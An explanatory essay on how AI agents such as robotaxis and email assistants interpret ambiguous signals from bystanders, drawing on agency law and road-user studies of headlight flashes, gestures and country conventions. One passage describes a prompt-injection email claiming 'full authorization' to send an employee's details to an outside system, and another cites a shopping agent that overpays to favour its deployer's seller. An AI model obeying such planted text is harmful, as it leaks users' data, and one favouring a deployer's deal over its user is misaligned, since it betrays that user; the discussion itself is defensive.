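# How AI agents should interpret ambiguous signals from bystanders who are not their principals

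## What is a bystander signal, and why is it hard for an agent to read?

A bystander signal is a sign that an agent receives from someone it does not work for. An agent is an AI system that acts with some independence, such as a driverless car or a program that reads and answers email. The signal may be a wave, a flash of headlights, a raised palm or a line in a message. People exchange such signals every day, and many of the conventions behind them are unwritten. An agent that works among people has to work out what each signal means, whom the sender was addressing and whether to act on it.

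### One flash of the headlights

A driverless taxi carrying one passenger has stopped, waiting to turn across the oncoming lane into a side street. A van is approaching in that lane. The taxi should not turn if the van keeps its speed, but the van's driver still has ample room to brake and give way. The driver flashes the headlights once.

| What the van driver may mean | What the taxi should do |
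|---|---|
| "Go ahead, I will wait" | Turn, provided the van really is slowing and nothing else is coming |
| "I am coming through" | Stay put |
| "Your lights are off" | Switch them on; the flash has no bearing on the turn |
| "Hazard ahead" | Take care, though the hazard probably lies on the road the taxi is about to leave |
| A message to someone else | Disregard it, but watch for the other person to move |

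The top two rows cause most of the trouble because they are opposites, road users send both, and the light looks the same in each. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) groups behaviours by purpose, drawing on earlier field studies of road users who wanted the same piece of road. It lists flashing headlights under yielding, under showing that one will go first, and under asking a slower vehicle in front to speed up or move over.

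Britain's official Highway Code tries to limit a headlight flash to one meaning. Its *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* says that drivers should flash only to let others know that they are there, and that nobody should ever assume a flash is an invitation to proceed. But Safe Driving for Life's *Communicating with other road users*, a British driver-training page, warns that in practice people also flash to say thanks or to point out a fault on another vehicle. *Signalling*, a study page for learner drivers, adds that the driver may have flashed by accident.

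A driver who understands what a signal means may still be wrong about whom it is for. In Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* (2021), an examiner describes a test in which the candidate, Emily, was about to steer around some parked cars. An oncoming car, slowing to turn into a side road, flashed its headlights. Emily said the driver was flashing her through, and went. A second driver was waiting to pull out of that side road, with the parked cars blocking their view. This driver appeared to react to the same flash and drove into Emily's path. Emily braked hard and avoided a collision. The examiner does not claim to know whom the flash was for, and acknowledges that the second driver might have pulled out anyway.

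Markkula and colleagues give a general reason for such misunderstandings, which is that everyone at a junction sees only part of the scene and has little access to what the others intend. Two people can therefore judge the same moment differently without either being careless. The van driver may be flashing at a pedestrian the taxi's sensors cannot detect, or may have missed a cyclist the sensors can detect. Human drivers sometimes clear this up by looking at each other, but a driverless car's sensors do not visibly turn towards what they detect, so the van driver cannot tell by looking at the taxi whether it has registered the flash.

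### Principals, agents and bystanders

The word "principal" comes from agency law, the law about people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes the definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of that law. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees to be represented by another, the agent, who consents to do the work and to remain under the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) opens with a passage from the Restatement that describes such relationships as usually having three parties: the agent, the principal, and the third parties with whom the agent deals.

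The definitions need to be looser for an AI agent. Software does not consent to anything, and no court can fine it, so Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, caution against treating a software agent as equivalent to a human one. The structure still applies, however. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it is supposed to follow. A bystander is anyone else the agent meets. This category is broader than the third party in law, who is typically buying or selling something. It includes the van driver, who only wants to get past the taxi. Riedl and Desai observe that computer science has mostly considered the agent and whoever programs or uses it, and has neglected everyone else.

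A robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, has at least two principals. The company decides how the car drives, and the passenger decides where it goes. They may want the taxi to interpret the flash differently. A passenger who is late for a train would like the taxi to take it as "go ahead", while the company, which will be held responsible for a crash, would rather the taxi wait. Riedl and Desai describe a similar conflict in shopping, where an agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that deployed it has an arrangement with the seller.

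An email assistant's principals are the user whose mail it handles, the business that deploys it, and, in the background, the developer of the underlying model. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes similar roles, with instructions coming from OpenAI, developers and users, and a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between those instructions.

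Anthropic distinguishes operators from users by their role in the conversation, not by what kind of entity they are. By the same reasoning, the van's driver is still a bystander even if they are an engineer at the taxi company on their way home.

None of the principals has told the taxi what to do about a van flashing its lights, and nobody could write instructions for every such case. Under agency law, a human agent in this position has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent whose principal wants a document sent by overnight mail but doesn't name a courier, so the agent picks one. Similarly, a passenger who asks to go to the railway station leaves it to the car to handle the junctions, which includes interpreting signals from strangers.

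A bystander can still have a claim on the agent. Anthropic wants its models to care about the wellbeing of people who are not their principals, for instance by being honest with the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. A police officer directing traffic is also a bystander, and drivers must obey the officer whatever their passengers want.

### Formal signals, informal signals and movement cues

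The officer's raised palm is a formal signal, which means the law defines its meaning. The van's flash is an informal signal, a deliberate sign whose meaning comes from custom. If the van slows down, that is a movement cue, which is information others can get from how a road user moves, whether or not the driver means anything by it.

Markkula and colleagues make a related distinction based on a behaviour's physical effects. A behaviour is implicit communication if it changes the road user's own movement or perception and others can also infer something from it, as when a driver brakes early. It is explicit communication if it only signals, as with a hand gesture, the horn or a flash. This test separates the movement cue from the officer's palm and the van's flash, but it puts those two in the same class, and only their legal status distinguishes them.

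The Highway Code separates legal requirements from advice. Rule 105, on obeying police officers, traffic officers, traffic wardens and school crossing patrols, uses the word "MUST" in capitals and cites the statutes behind it. Rules 110 and 111, on flashing headlights, cite no statutes, so the single official meaning of a flash is advice. A driver who flashes to mean "after you" departs from that advice, but this doesn't change how other drivers will interpret the flash. Under Rule 106, however, police may flash their headlights from behind to stop a driver, who must then pull over as soon as it is safe. A flash can therefore be a formal or informal signal depending on who gives it, and software that classified signals by appearance alone would confuse the two.

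A driver who waves another through is asking the other to move and also signalling an intention to wait. According to Markkula and colleagues, a road user involved in the conflict arguably can't make the request without also signalling that intention; only someone outside the conflict, such as a traffic officer, can make the request alone. The taxi can therefore check whether the van's flash means "go ahead" by watching whether the van brakes. Braking is consistent with that meaning, which becomes much less likely if the van holds its speed. The taxi can't test the officer's raised palm this way, because the officer isn't travelling anywhere.

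The taxi should watch the van's lights as well as its speed. A flash might be a warning that the taxi's own headlamps are off or that a tree has fallen round the next bend, and the taxi couldn't learn either from the van's speed. At this junction, watching speed alone would work fairly well, although movement can mislead too. The car that flashed at Emily was slowing because its driver wanted to turn.

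### Three ways to fail

An agent can understand a signal correctly and still be wrong to obey it. Insurance Times' *Criminals gangs tricking motorists before intentionally crashing into them* describes a fraud that British investigators call "flash for cash", in which a driver flashes their headlights to let someone out of a junction, then hits them on purpose to claim for whiplash, vehicle recovery and car hire. The victim correctly reads the flash as "go ahead", but the sender is lying. An honest driver can do similar harm by waving a car into the path of a motorcycle that neither has seen. After such a collision, the car that moved may well look at fault to an onlooker.

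An agent can also ignore a signal that it should have followed. A self-driving taxi that stays still when an officer beckons it forward blocks the junction and breaks the law, and the delay may hurt someone if the officer is clearing a path for an ambulance. If the taxi ignores a friendly warning that its lights are off, it keeps driving in the dark without them.

Misreading is a separate fault, in which the agent gets the message itself wrong. If the taxi reads the van driver's "I am coming through" as "go ahead", it pulls out in front of a moving van. The reverse mistake is less dangerous, since the taxi merely waits for a van that has stopped. Taking a signal meant for somebody else as its own may be the most awkward misreading, because that person could be about to move as well.

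A rule that reduces one of these failures tends to increase another. Suppose the company programs its cars never to act on strangers' signals. The flash-for-cash gang can no longer trick them, and no car turns because of a flash meant for a pedestrian. But when the traffic lights fail at a busy crossing and an officer directs traffic by hand, the car is stranded. The company could make an exception for officers, but then the software must tell an officer from a man in a yellow jacket, and every error means a signal wrongly obeyed or wrongly ignored. Obeying anyone who gestures with confidence would free the car at the crossing, but it would also let any passer-by stop it or send it down the wrong street.

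Waiting until the meaning is certain can also be a mistake. *Signalling* includes, among its questions for a learner driver who has just been flashed, whether it is safe to move and whether staying put is causing a hold-up. Anthropic similarly holds that unhelpfulness in software is never "trivially 'safe'" and that excess caution has real downsides. Making a rule stricter or looser mostly exchanges one kind of error for another. To reduce both, the agent needs better information about who the sender is and what they mean. Rule 111 of the Highway Code forbids drivers to assume that a flash is an invitation, then tells them to use their own judgement and proceed carefully. The taxi may therefore still turn, but only if there is a reason to do so besides the flash.

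The same difficulty arises when an assistant working through its user's email finds a message from an outside company that ends "please forward this to your whole team". The sender may be a supplier with a new delivery date that the team needs. The line may also be boilerplate that nobody expects anyone to act on, or a prompt injection, which is text planted in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack of this kind, written as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring, which claimed that the assistant had "full authorization" to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

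Anthropic's guidance is to treat instructions inside an email as information, not commands. The assistant must still decide what to do with that information. If the user has asked it to pass supplier notices on to the team, it should forward a genuine one. If the user asked only for a summary, it should not forward the notice, though it might mention the sender's request in the summary.

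## How often do road users signal to each other, and do they act on the signals?

Drivers and pedestrians seldom signal to each other at ordinary crossings, where most people decide what to do by watching how the other is moving. They signal more when it is unclear who should go first. Field experiments suggest that signals can still have a large effect, with a raised hand or a stare making some drivers stop who would otherwise have driven on.

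### Counting signals at six crossings

In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues counted the signals between drivers and pedestrians at six crossings without traffic lights in Leeds, Munich and Athens. All six were on city roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and pedestrians had priority at only one, a zebra crossing in Munich.

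Observers worked in pairs on weekdays in November and December 2017, avoiding the rush hour because individual encounters were too hard to follow then. One observer watched a pedestrian who seemed about to cross in front of an approaching vehicle, and the other watched the driver. They described what they saw into a voice recorder until the pedestrian reached the far side, then filled in a shared checklist of 99 possible events. The researchers later merged these events into 20 categories, so a wave and a raised hand both count as hand gestures. The pairs made 989 observations, but in 288 of them the pedestrian and the driver never had to deal with each other, which left 701 interactions.

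| Behaviour | Times recorded | Interactions in which observers could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Driver honked | 0 | 697 |
| Driver flashed the headlights | 2 | 697 |
| Driver made a hand gesture | 19 (4%) | 475 |
| Pedestrian made a hand gesture | 38 (5%) | 700 |
| Pedestrian looked towards the vehicle | 620 (89%) | 697 |

The figure for drivers' gestures is the least certain because observers had no usable view of the driver's hands in about a third of the interactions, including all 25 at a spot in Munich where people jaywalk. They also planned to record eye contact but dropped it after trial runs because they couldn't be sure when it happened.

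Drivers responded much more often by changing speed. At the zebra crossing, 73% slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At the Munich intersection, where drivers had priority, about a fifth slowed and about a fifth stopped.

The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed at one of the three intersections. In Leeds and Athens, people reported using more information from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, than from the driver. About half of them said they had used nothing from the driver. The Munich answers showed no clear difference, but only 14 people took part there. The comparison is also fairly crude because it counts how many of the listed cues each person chose, and someone who relied entirely on seeing the car brake would have chosen just one.

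Lee and colleagues conclude that people on roads like these coordinate mainly through movement, and that driverless cars may have little need for explicit signals there. They expect more signalling at lower speeds, at close range, and in deadlocks where each side waits for the other. Their method is suited to measuring how often people signal, but two flashes and 19 gestures are too few to compare with the interactions that had none, so it can't show what a signal achieves.

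Later research has mostly supported the emphasis on movement. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* introduces 15 newer studies and lists the primacy of vehicle movement first among their themes. In one of these studies, by Felbel and colleagues, motorway drivers in Germany kept a spoken diary of lane changes. Of the cues they described, 42% were movements, 45% were features of the situation, such as the spacing between vehicles, and only 13% were explicit cues, such as indicators.

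### Where nobody clearly has priority

Car parks have few formal rules about who goes first. For *Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (2020), Uttley, Lee and colleagues watched one at the main railway station in Leeds over four days in December 2017. Vehicles generally moved at less than 25 km/h. They recorded 66 encounters between a pedestrian and a driver, and 124 between two drivers.

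Pedestrians used hand gestures to communicate in 17% of their encounters with drivers, and drivers did so in 12%. Both rates are about three times those at the six crossings. People mostly used these gestures to say thank you or to show who should go first. The drivers' figure comes from six gestures in 52 encounters, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 23%. Some of the difference may also be due to the low speeds, which make gestures easier for both road users and observers to see.

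The encounters between two drivers are closer to the case of the taxi and the van. A third of them involved some signal from a vehicle, but most of these signals were turn indicators. Drivers flashed their headlights in three of the 124 encounters and honked in one. They gestured in 10 of the 105 encounters where the observers could see their hands.

When one driver signalled, the other kept going at the same speed in 16 of 45 cases (36%), compared with 111 of 203 (55%) when there was no signal. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance. We can also learn little from it about waves and flashes, because most of the signals were indicators. A driver who indicates is often already starting to turn, and the other driver may be reacting to the turn.

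Looking was more clearly associated with what drivers did. Drivers slowed down without stopping in 15 of the 23 encounters where the pedestrian did not look towards them, but in only 12 of the 43 where the pedestrian did. When the pedestrian looked, drivers more often either stopped completely or carried on at the same speed. Looking made no measurable difference to who went first. Uttley and colleagues suggest that a look prompts the driver to make a definite decision, while without one the driver is unsure whether the pedestrian has seen the car.

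*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) used video of everyday driving and also found that gestures were more common where the right of way was unclear than in regulated situations. Drivers gestured to settle who should go, and pedestrians gestured to say thank you. The study included only cases in which the driver yielded, so it can't show whether a gesture made anyone yield.

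*Agreeing to Cross* (2017) reports similar behaviour in pedestrians, who communicated their intention through some form of attention in more than 90% of crossings, most often by looking towards the approaching vehicle. They nodded or gestured in 15% of crossings, usually in response to something the driver had done. They often did this to thank or acknowledge the driver, and sometimes to let the driver go first.

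Lee and Domeyer describe a study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which American drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues with each other in 60% of encounters. Two-way exchanges between moving road users were least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, so road layout seems to affect how much people need to communicate. Lee and Domeyer also report that explicit cues become more frequent as road users get closer to each other.

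*Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method that estimates from people's behaviour what they were giving weight to. Changes in speed, time gaps and pedestrians' pauses were important at designated crossings, while distance and mutual looking mattered more where people crossed elsewhere.

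Neither the six-site study nor the car-park study covered a junction with failed traffic lights or a street too narrow for two vehicles to pass. Road users probably signal more in both places, but neither study measured how much more.

### When a gesture disagrees with the priority rule

Kitazaki and Myhre, in *Effects of Non-Verbal Communication Cues on Decisions and Confidence of Drivers*, tested whether a gesture can lead drivers to depart from the usual rule. They interviewed 65 people from Iowa City, all aged 30 or over. Each person watched overhead animations of two cars that would reach an uncontrolled intersection at the same moment. One car represented their own, and the other kept a constant speed, sped up or slowed down.

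In some versions of the animation, the other car's driver also made a gesture, which the experimenter acted out beforehand. The driver always slowed down when waving "go ahead" and sped up when showing a "stop" palm. The animation ended before the cars met. People then rated how often they would yield in that situation, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and how confident they were about the other driver's intention. The yielding ratings are therefore self-reports rather than observations of behavior.

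The table shows how their answers changed compared with a car that kept a constant speed.

| Situation | Other car slows | Other car slows and its driver waves "go ahead" | Other car speeds up and its driver shows a "stop" palm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars going straight on, paths crossing | Yield less often; confidence unchanged | Yield less often still; more confident | Yield more often; more confident |
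| Participant turning left, other car has priority | Yielding unchanged; less confident | Yield less often; less confident | Yielding unchanged; less confident |
| Participant going straight on with priority, other car turning left | Yield less often; more confident | Much the same as for slowing alone | Yield more often; confidence still low |

When the cars' paths crossed, the official rule gave priority to the car on the right. Most participants knew this, but it made no significant difference to their answers. They tended to say they would yield whichever side they were on, and they were unsure what the other driver meant to do. When the other car slowed down, they were more willing to go but no more confident. Adding the wave increased both their willingness and their confidence.

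The participant turning left is in the same position as the taxi waiting to turn across the van's path. The oncoming car has priority, and its driver seems to be giving it up. Slowing alone did not change how often people said they would yield. They said so less often when the driver also waved, so the wave led some of them to go against the priority rule. They were still less confident about the driver's intention than when the car kept coming. Kitazaki and Myhre interpret this as caution about accepting the offer.

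Participants who had priority because they were going straight on also became more likely to yield when a turning driver showed a "stop" palm and sped up. Their average rating for yielding was 4.12, compared with 4.94 when a driver who did have priority gave the same cues. Some might therefore still have driven on in front of a car that was not going to stop.

Signals were easier to use in the interviews than on the road, because participants could take as long as they liked to answer and didn't have to spot a hand behind a windscreen. Each gesture also came with a matching movement, so the experiment can't show how drivers respond to someone who waves them on without slowing down.

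Research on driverless cars with external displays gives some idea of how people respond when a car's signal conflicts with its movement. In a virtual-reality study by Lau and colleagues, which Lee and Domeyer summarise, some cars displayed a message that they were yielding but did not yield. Three of 31 participants crossed unsafely in front of them. Nobody did so when the car had no display or one that only identified it as automated.

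*External human–machine interfaces* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) describes a related experiment in which participants met virtual cars with a light strip that came on when the car was going to stop. On the 19th encounter the strip lit up but the car kept going, and many participants stepped into the road. They had learned to trust the light and followed it even though the car's movement should have warned them. People may take more risks with virtual cars than with real ones, but the experiment shows how a reliable signal can draw attention away from movement.

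### Raised hands and stares

Observers in a car park can only record the signals people happen to give. In a field experiment, the researchers decide when a pedestrian signals, so they can more confidently attribute a change in drivers' behaviour to the signal.

Crowley-Koch (2008), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of a Raised Hand and Extended Arm*, tested these two pedestrian gestures at ten uncontrolled crosswalks in Chicago and West Michigan. Both made drivers significantly more likely to yield than no gesture did. Uttley and colleagues, citing a version published in 2011, report that drivers yielded 12% of the time on average without a gesture and up to 45% with one.

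*The Effects of Pedestrian Gestures on Motorist Yielding at Two-Lane Crosswalks* (Myers, 2021) repeated the experiment at three crosswalks in Oklahoma City. Both gestures again increased yielding at every site, with no visible difference between the two.

Other gestures have been less effective. *Interpersonal Communication and Issues for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stanciu, Eby and colleagues, 2017), a review of the research, describes an experiment by Zhuang and Wu that compared several. Yielding increased significantly, by 12.9%, only when the pedestrian bent the left arm at the elbow and held the palm towards the oncoming driver. People misunderstood many of the other gestures, and Zhuang and Wu concluded that a gesture has to be clear and easy to see.

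Pedestrians can also influence drivers by looking at them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes an experiment in France by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier involving 2,560 drivers. Four assistants waited at pedestrian crossings and either stared at the approaching driver's face or looked just above the driver's head. About 68% of drivers stopped when the assistant stared at them, compared with 55% when the assistant looked above them. The researchers suggest that drivers may have taken the stare as an unspoken order, or that brief eye contact may have created some goodwill. The stare could also have made it more obvious that the person wanted to cross.

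A stare affected who went first at the French crossings, but a look towards the driver had no such effect in the Leeds car park. Uttley and colleagues think the setting may explain the difference. Someone standing at a marked crossing obviously wants to cross, and a look may encourage the driver to follow a rule or custom that already favours the pedestrian. In a car park it is less obvious what the pedestrian wants or who should give way.

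The effect of a gesture is harder to isolate when pedestrians choose their own behaviour. In *Exploration of Pedestrian Assertiveness and Its Association with Driver Yielding Behavior*, Shaon, Schneider and colleagues (2018) filmed two uncontrolled crosswalks in Wisconsin and sorted pedestrians into three levels of assertiveness. Drivers yielded to 71% of the most assertive pedestrians, 30% of the middle group and 3% of the least assertive. These gaps are much larger than those in the experiments, but assertiveness may not account for all of them, since a pedestrian may be bolder because the approaching car is already slow or still far away.

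The experiments measure how a signal affects human drivers, many of whom would otherwise not stop. A driverless car that already stops for everyone waiting at a crosswalk would gain little from recognising a raised hand there. It might gain more from recognising a pedestrian who is waving it on, because otherwise it could keep waiting for someone who does not intend to cross.

### Can an agent ignore signals because they are rare?

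The low counts have been used in a debate about the design of driverless cars. The first argument that de Winter and Dodou record against external displays is that drivers so rarely use explicit signals that removing the driver leaves no gap for a display to fill. They cite Lee and colleagues as evidence. This argument is about the signals a car sends. A company that leaves displays off its cars still can't stop people from waving at them.

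Evidence from Leeds and Boston suggests that signals are more common in difficult situations than in easy ones. An average taken mostly from ordinary crossings therefore understates how often a car will meet a signal when it is unsure what to do. The low average does not show that a car can safely ignore the signals it receives.

Low rates of gesturing also add up across a fleet. About one pedestrian in 18 gestured at the six European sites. At that rate, a robotaxi that met 50 such pedestrians a day would encounter two or three gestures, and a fleet of 1,000 would encounter about 2,700. Many would probably be thank-yous that need no response. None of these studies measured how often ignoring a gesture would have led to a worse outcome, which a company would need to know.

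The argument from rarity is still fairly persuasive at ordinary crossings. A car can detect whether a pedestrian is slowing or stepping forward, and a gesture often confirms what the movement already shows. In the Iowa experiment, the "go ahead" wave added nothing when the participant already had priority and the other car was slowing.

But movement is sometimes hard to interpret. Uttley and colleagues cite research by Habibovic and Davidsson on collisions involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. In 70% of cases, the person had seen the vehicle but misunderstood the situation or made a poor plan. Seeing a vehicle is therefore often not enough to understand what will happen next, though the figure doesn't show that a signal would have prevented those collisions.

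Movement is least helpful in a deadlock. If the taxi and the van have both stopped, their speed doesn't show what either driver intends, and a wave from the van's driver may be the only new information the taxi gets. The taxi could instead edge forward and see whether the van stays put, as human drivers sometimes do at intersections. But if the van's driver also edges forward at the same moment, both vehicles will move into the space they were trying to keep clear.

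Counts of everyday encounters are an even poorer guide to how much formal signals matter. A self-driving car may go weeks without meeting a police officer directing traffic, but it still has to obey any it meets.

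## What do flashes, waves and horns mean, and how much does it vary by place?

The meaning of a headlight flash depends on how local drivers use it. In some parts of Japan it means "go ahead" and in others "I am not giving way". British drivers use it for at least three purposes. The meanings of horns and hand gestures also vary by place. Drivers also give way more readily in some countries than in others, which affects how far the taxi should trust a flash even where everyone agrees on its meaning.

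### How a flash gets its meaning

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis explained how an arbitrary practice can become settled without anyone agreeing to it. His account is arguably still the standard view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people benefit from fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Drivers choosing a side of the road face a similar problem, though a mismatch is much worse.

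A convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a problem of this kind whenever it comes up. Lewis's definition has five conditions:

1. Everyone in the group follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes.
4. Everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with the first, would have had the same support if people had followed it instead.

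All of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The fifth condition explains the taxi's difficulty. Drivers could use a flash to give way or to refuse, and either would work if everyone did the same. A traveller therefore can't tell the local meaning from the flash itself, and has to learn it by asking or by watching what drivers do after they flash. Asking may not help much, because people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as the philosopher Tyler Burge objected to Lewis. A driver who has never driven abroad may think that a flash simply means "go".

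Conventions can begin informally. Japanese drivers say thank you by briefly switching on their hazard lights. A Tokyo driving instructor quoted by Kotaku says driving schools don't teach this, and traces the habit to lorry drivers, who couldn't easily wave out of the window. Zwischengas' *Die Lichthupe als dringende Innovation der Fünfzigerjahre* (2011) describes how a German motoring magazine campaigned in 1955 for cars to have a headlight flasher. The magazine's first argument was that it would be a cheap and effective overtaking signal, and overtaking is still one of the flash's main uses in Germany.

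Lewis's definition requires nearly everyone to conform, so it suits driving on the left better than flashing, though he allowed that a practice could be a convention to a greater or lesser degree. Another critic, Margaret Gilbert, argued that sending thank-you notes can be a convention even in a circle where few people still send them. On that view, the Highway Code's single meaning for a flash, "I am here", might count as a convention even though many drivers flash for other reasons. Lewis's definition is more useful to the taxi, which needs to predict what the van's driver will do.

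The third condition also matters. A "flash for cash" fraudster wants the collision that the victim is trying to avoid, so even an agent that knew the local convention perfectly could be deceived.

### One country, two meanings

*ドライバー間の慣習的合図「パッシング」の危険性に関するモデル分析* (Fukuyama and Kita, 2000), a Japanese study of the dangers of the headlight flash, uses game theory to analyse what happens when neighbouring regions give the flash opposite meanings. It models a T-junction without traffic lights. One driver on the main road has priority, and another is waiting to turn out of the side road with the car's nose slightly over the line. If neither stops, they will collide.

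| | Waiting driver reads "go ahead" | Waiting driver reads "I am coming through" |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road driver means "go ahead" and stops | The waiting driver turns | Both wait |
| Main-road driver means "I am coming through" and keeps going | They collide | The waiting driver stays put |

Suppose the main-road driver gains *A* and loses *B* by giving way, and flashing takes a small effort *ε*. The waiting driver gains *D* from being let out. If both understand the flash as "go ahead", the main-road driver's payoff is *A* − *B* − *ε* and the waiting driver's is *D*. If both understand it as "I am coming through", the payoffs are −*ε* and 0.

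Each shared meaning is a Nash equilibrium, so neither driver can do better by changing alone. In a third equilibrium, nobody flashes and everyone ignores flashes. This leaves some risk of a crash, because a waiting driver who gets no signal sometimes misjudges the gap and pulls out.

Fukuyama and Kita assume that *A* is larger than *B*, which makes "go ahead" the better meaning for both drivers. But their model contains only two cars. They acknowledge that a driver who gives way may draw someone else into a crash, and that "I am coming through" could be the safer meaning when other road users are considered.

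Fukuyama and Kita then simulated 81 drivers on a grid divided into three bands. Drivers in one outer band began by reading a flash as "go ahead", those in the other read it as "I am coming through", and those in the middle did not understand it. Each driver met only the eight nearest neighbours and adopted whichever reading worked best given theirs. Only one of the five reported settings ended with a single meaning, "I am coming through". In two others, regions with each meaning survived side by side, with a high risk of crashes along the border. Raising the penalty for accidents in the model did not reliably help, so higher fines might not either.

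In a fourth setting, drivers who used the flash to mean "I am coming through" ended up next to drivers who didn't understand it. The border between the two groups was dangerous too, because the second group ignored what the first meant as a warning. A company that made its robotaxis disregard every flash would put them in much the same position as the second group.

The simulation shows that two meanings can persist even when no driver is being foolish. It is weaker evidence about real Japanese roads because its payoffs are invented and its drivers know exactly how their neighbours read a flash. Fukuyama and Kita call for field research on how the meanings spread.

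### Comparing countries

*Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, with driving customs collected from research papers, blogs and experts. The table below combines its entries with two journalistic sources. Stripes Okinawa's *Japan tip of the day honk your horn with caution* advises Americans living in Japan, and Pulse Uganda's *Flashing Your Headlights?* (2024) reprints a New York Times article in which American driving experts discuss headlight flashing.

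| Country | Headlight flash | Horn |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | "I am about to overtake" or "I am about to merge" | Very uncommon; legal only as a warning |
| India | Shows what a driver intends at junctions without traffic lights | Very common, for traffic, anger and greetings |
| Italy | A warning; thanks or a greeting in some regions | Very common, for traffic and social purposes |
| Japan | "Go ahead" in some areas, "I am not giving way" in others | A quick honk may give way or say thanks; even a warning may come across as road rage |
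| United States | Usually a hazard ahead; sometimes thanks or "go ahead" | Uncommon outside big cities; mostly for traffic |

Nobody should load such a table into a car, since some of what Dong and colleagues list under "double flashing" seems to be about hazard lights. They give the British meaning as a warning that one's own vehicle has a problem or must stop urgently, and the Japanese meaning as thanks or apology, which Kotaku describes as a use of the hazard lights. The confusion may come from the everyday Chinese term for hazard lights, *shuangshan*, which literally means "double flash".

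There are even fewer entries on gestures, with one or two for each country. A French driver raises a hand in thanks, a German beckons another driver forward, and a Canadian raises a palm to signal yielding or stopping. A palm raised to yield would mean nearly the opposite of a police officer's raised palm, which means stop. But the list can't show whether the Canadian habit is unusual or just wasn't mentioned elsewhere. Dong and colleagues also note that a plain wave means thanks in some cultures and an invitation to proceed in others. This ambiguity is more serious for a driverless car because both meanings are polite and either can occur at the same junction.

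National entries also omit regional differences. Terence McDonnell, a New York State Police sergeant, says in the Pulse Uganda reprint that a signal accepted in one part of the United States can mean something entirely different in another. The only custom he considers universal on American interstates is flashing to tell a lorry driver there is room to change lanes.

In the same article, Robert Gillmer, who heads an association of driving schools, warns that a driver who has flashed to give way may decide to go after all if the other driver is slow to respond. A flash that meant "go ahead" may therefore no longer mean it a few seconds later, and this risk is greater for a cautious car that is slow to decide.

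### Official meanings and everyday ones

Official rules on flashing headlights also differ. The British Highway Code allows drivers to flash only to show that they are there. German traffic law permits flashing in just a few situations, and California's vehicle code treats a brief flash from behind as a request to let the other car overtake. Drivers everywhere have also added their own uses.

Renge (1995), in *交通空間での対人相互作用*, a Japanese dissertation on how people interact in traffic, describes a signal used on motorways at night. When a lorry driver wants to pull out to overtake, the driver coming up behind in the faster lane switches off the headlights for a moment to let the lorry in, and the lorry driver thanks them with the hazard lights. Long-distance drivers know this signal well, even though driving without headlights is illegal. By contrast, the law recognises cyclists' hand signals,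 but Renge reports that hardly anyone in the Osaka region uses them.

People can misunderstand a signal even when it has an official meaning. Renge describes a 1979 experiment by Drury and Pietraszewski, who showed drivers slides of cyclists signalling and asked what each cyclist was about to do. Drivers were right 86% of the time for a left turn and 65% for a stop. They understood the lawful signal for a right turn less often (65%) than an unlawful one (78%), and they did worse when the arm signal disagreed with the cyclist's position or other movements. The drivers were evidently using those cues as well as the arm signal, which is sensible unless they misread the official signal.

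Signals with more than one meaning can also cause crashes. In a case that Renge takes from the psychologist Nagayama, a lorry on the road from Kyoto to Nara signalled right, moved slightly left and slowed down. Japanese drivers at the time used the right indicator both to show that they were turning and to tell a following driver to overtake. The driver of a bus behind took the signal as an offer to let him pass and pulled out, just as the lorry turned right into a narrow side road. The lorry's slowing and its move to the left both fitted that reading, so watching its movement would not have alerted the bus driver to the mistake.

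### What drivers say they mean

Three surveys give some idea of how common each use of the flash is. The oldest is a Japanese survey by the International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences, published in 1992. Renge reports that of the 1,250 men and women approached in the regions around Tokyo and Osaka, 824 gave usable replies. They rated 23 informal signals by how often they gave and received them and whether they found them useful.

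On a scale from 0 (rarely) to 2 (often), drivers rated how often they use the flash to give way at 0.86 and to call for attention at 0.34. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (useful), giving way scored 0.49 and calling for attention −0.04. Fukuyama and Kita, who reproduce these figures, treat the call for attention as meaning roughly "I am not giving way". Drivers reported giving this flash about as often as receiving it (0.335 and 0.333), which doesn't support Fukuyama and Kita's claim that drivers often receive it but don't give it. The figures also combine both regions, so they don't indicate where each meaning is more common.

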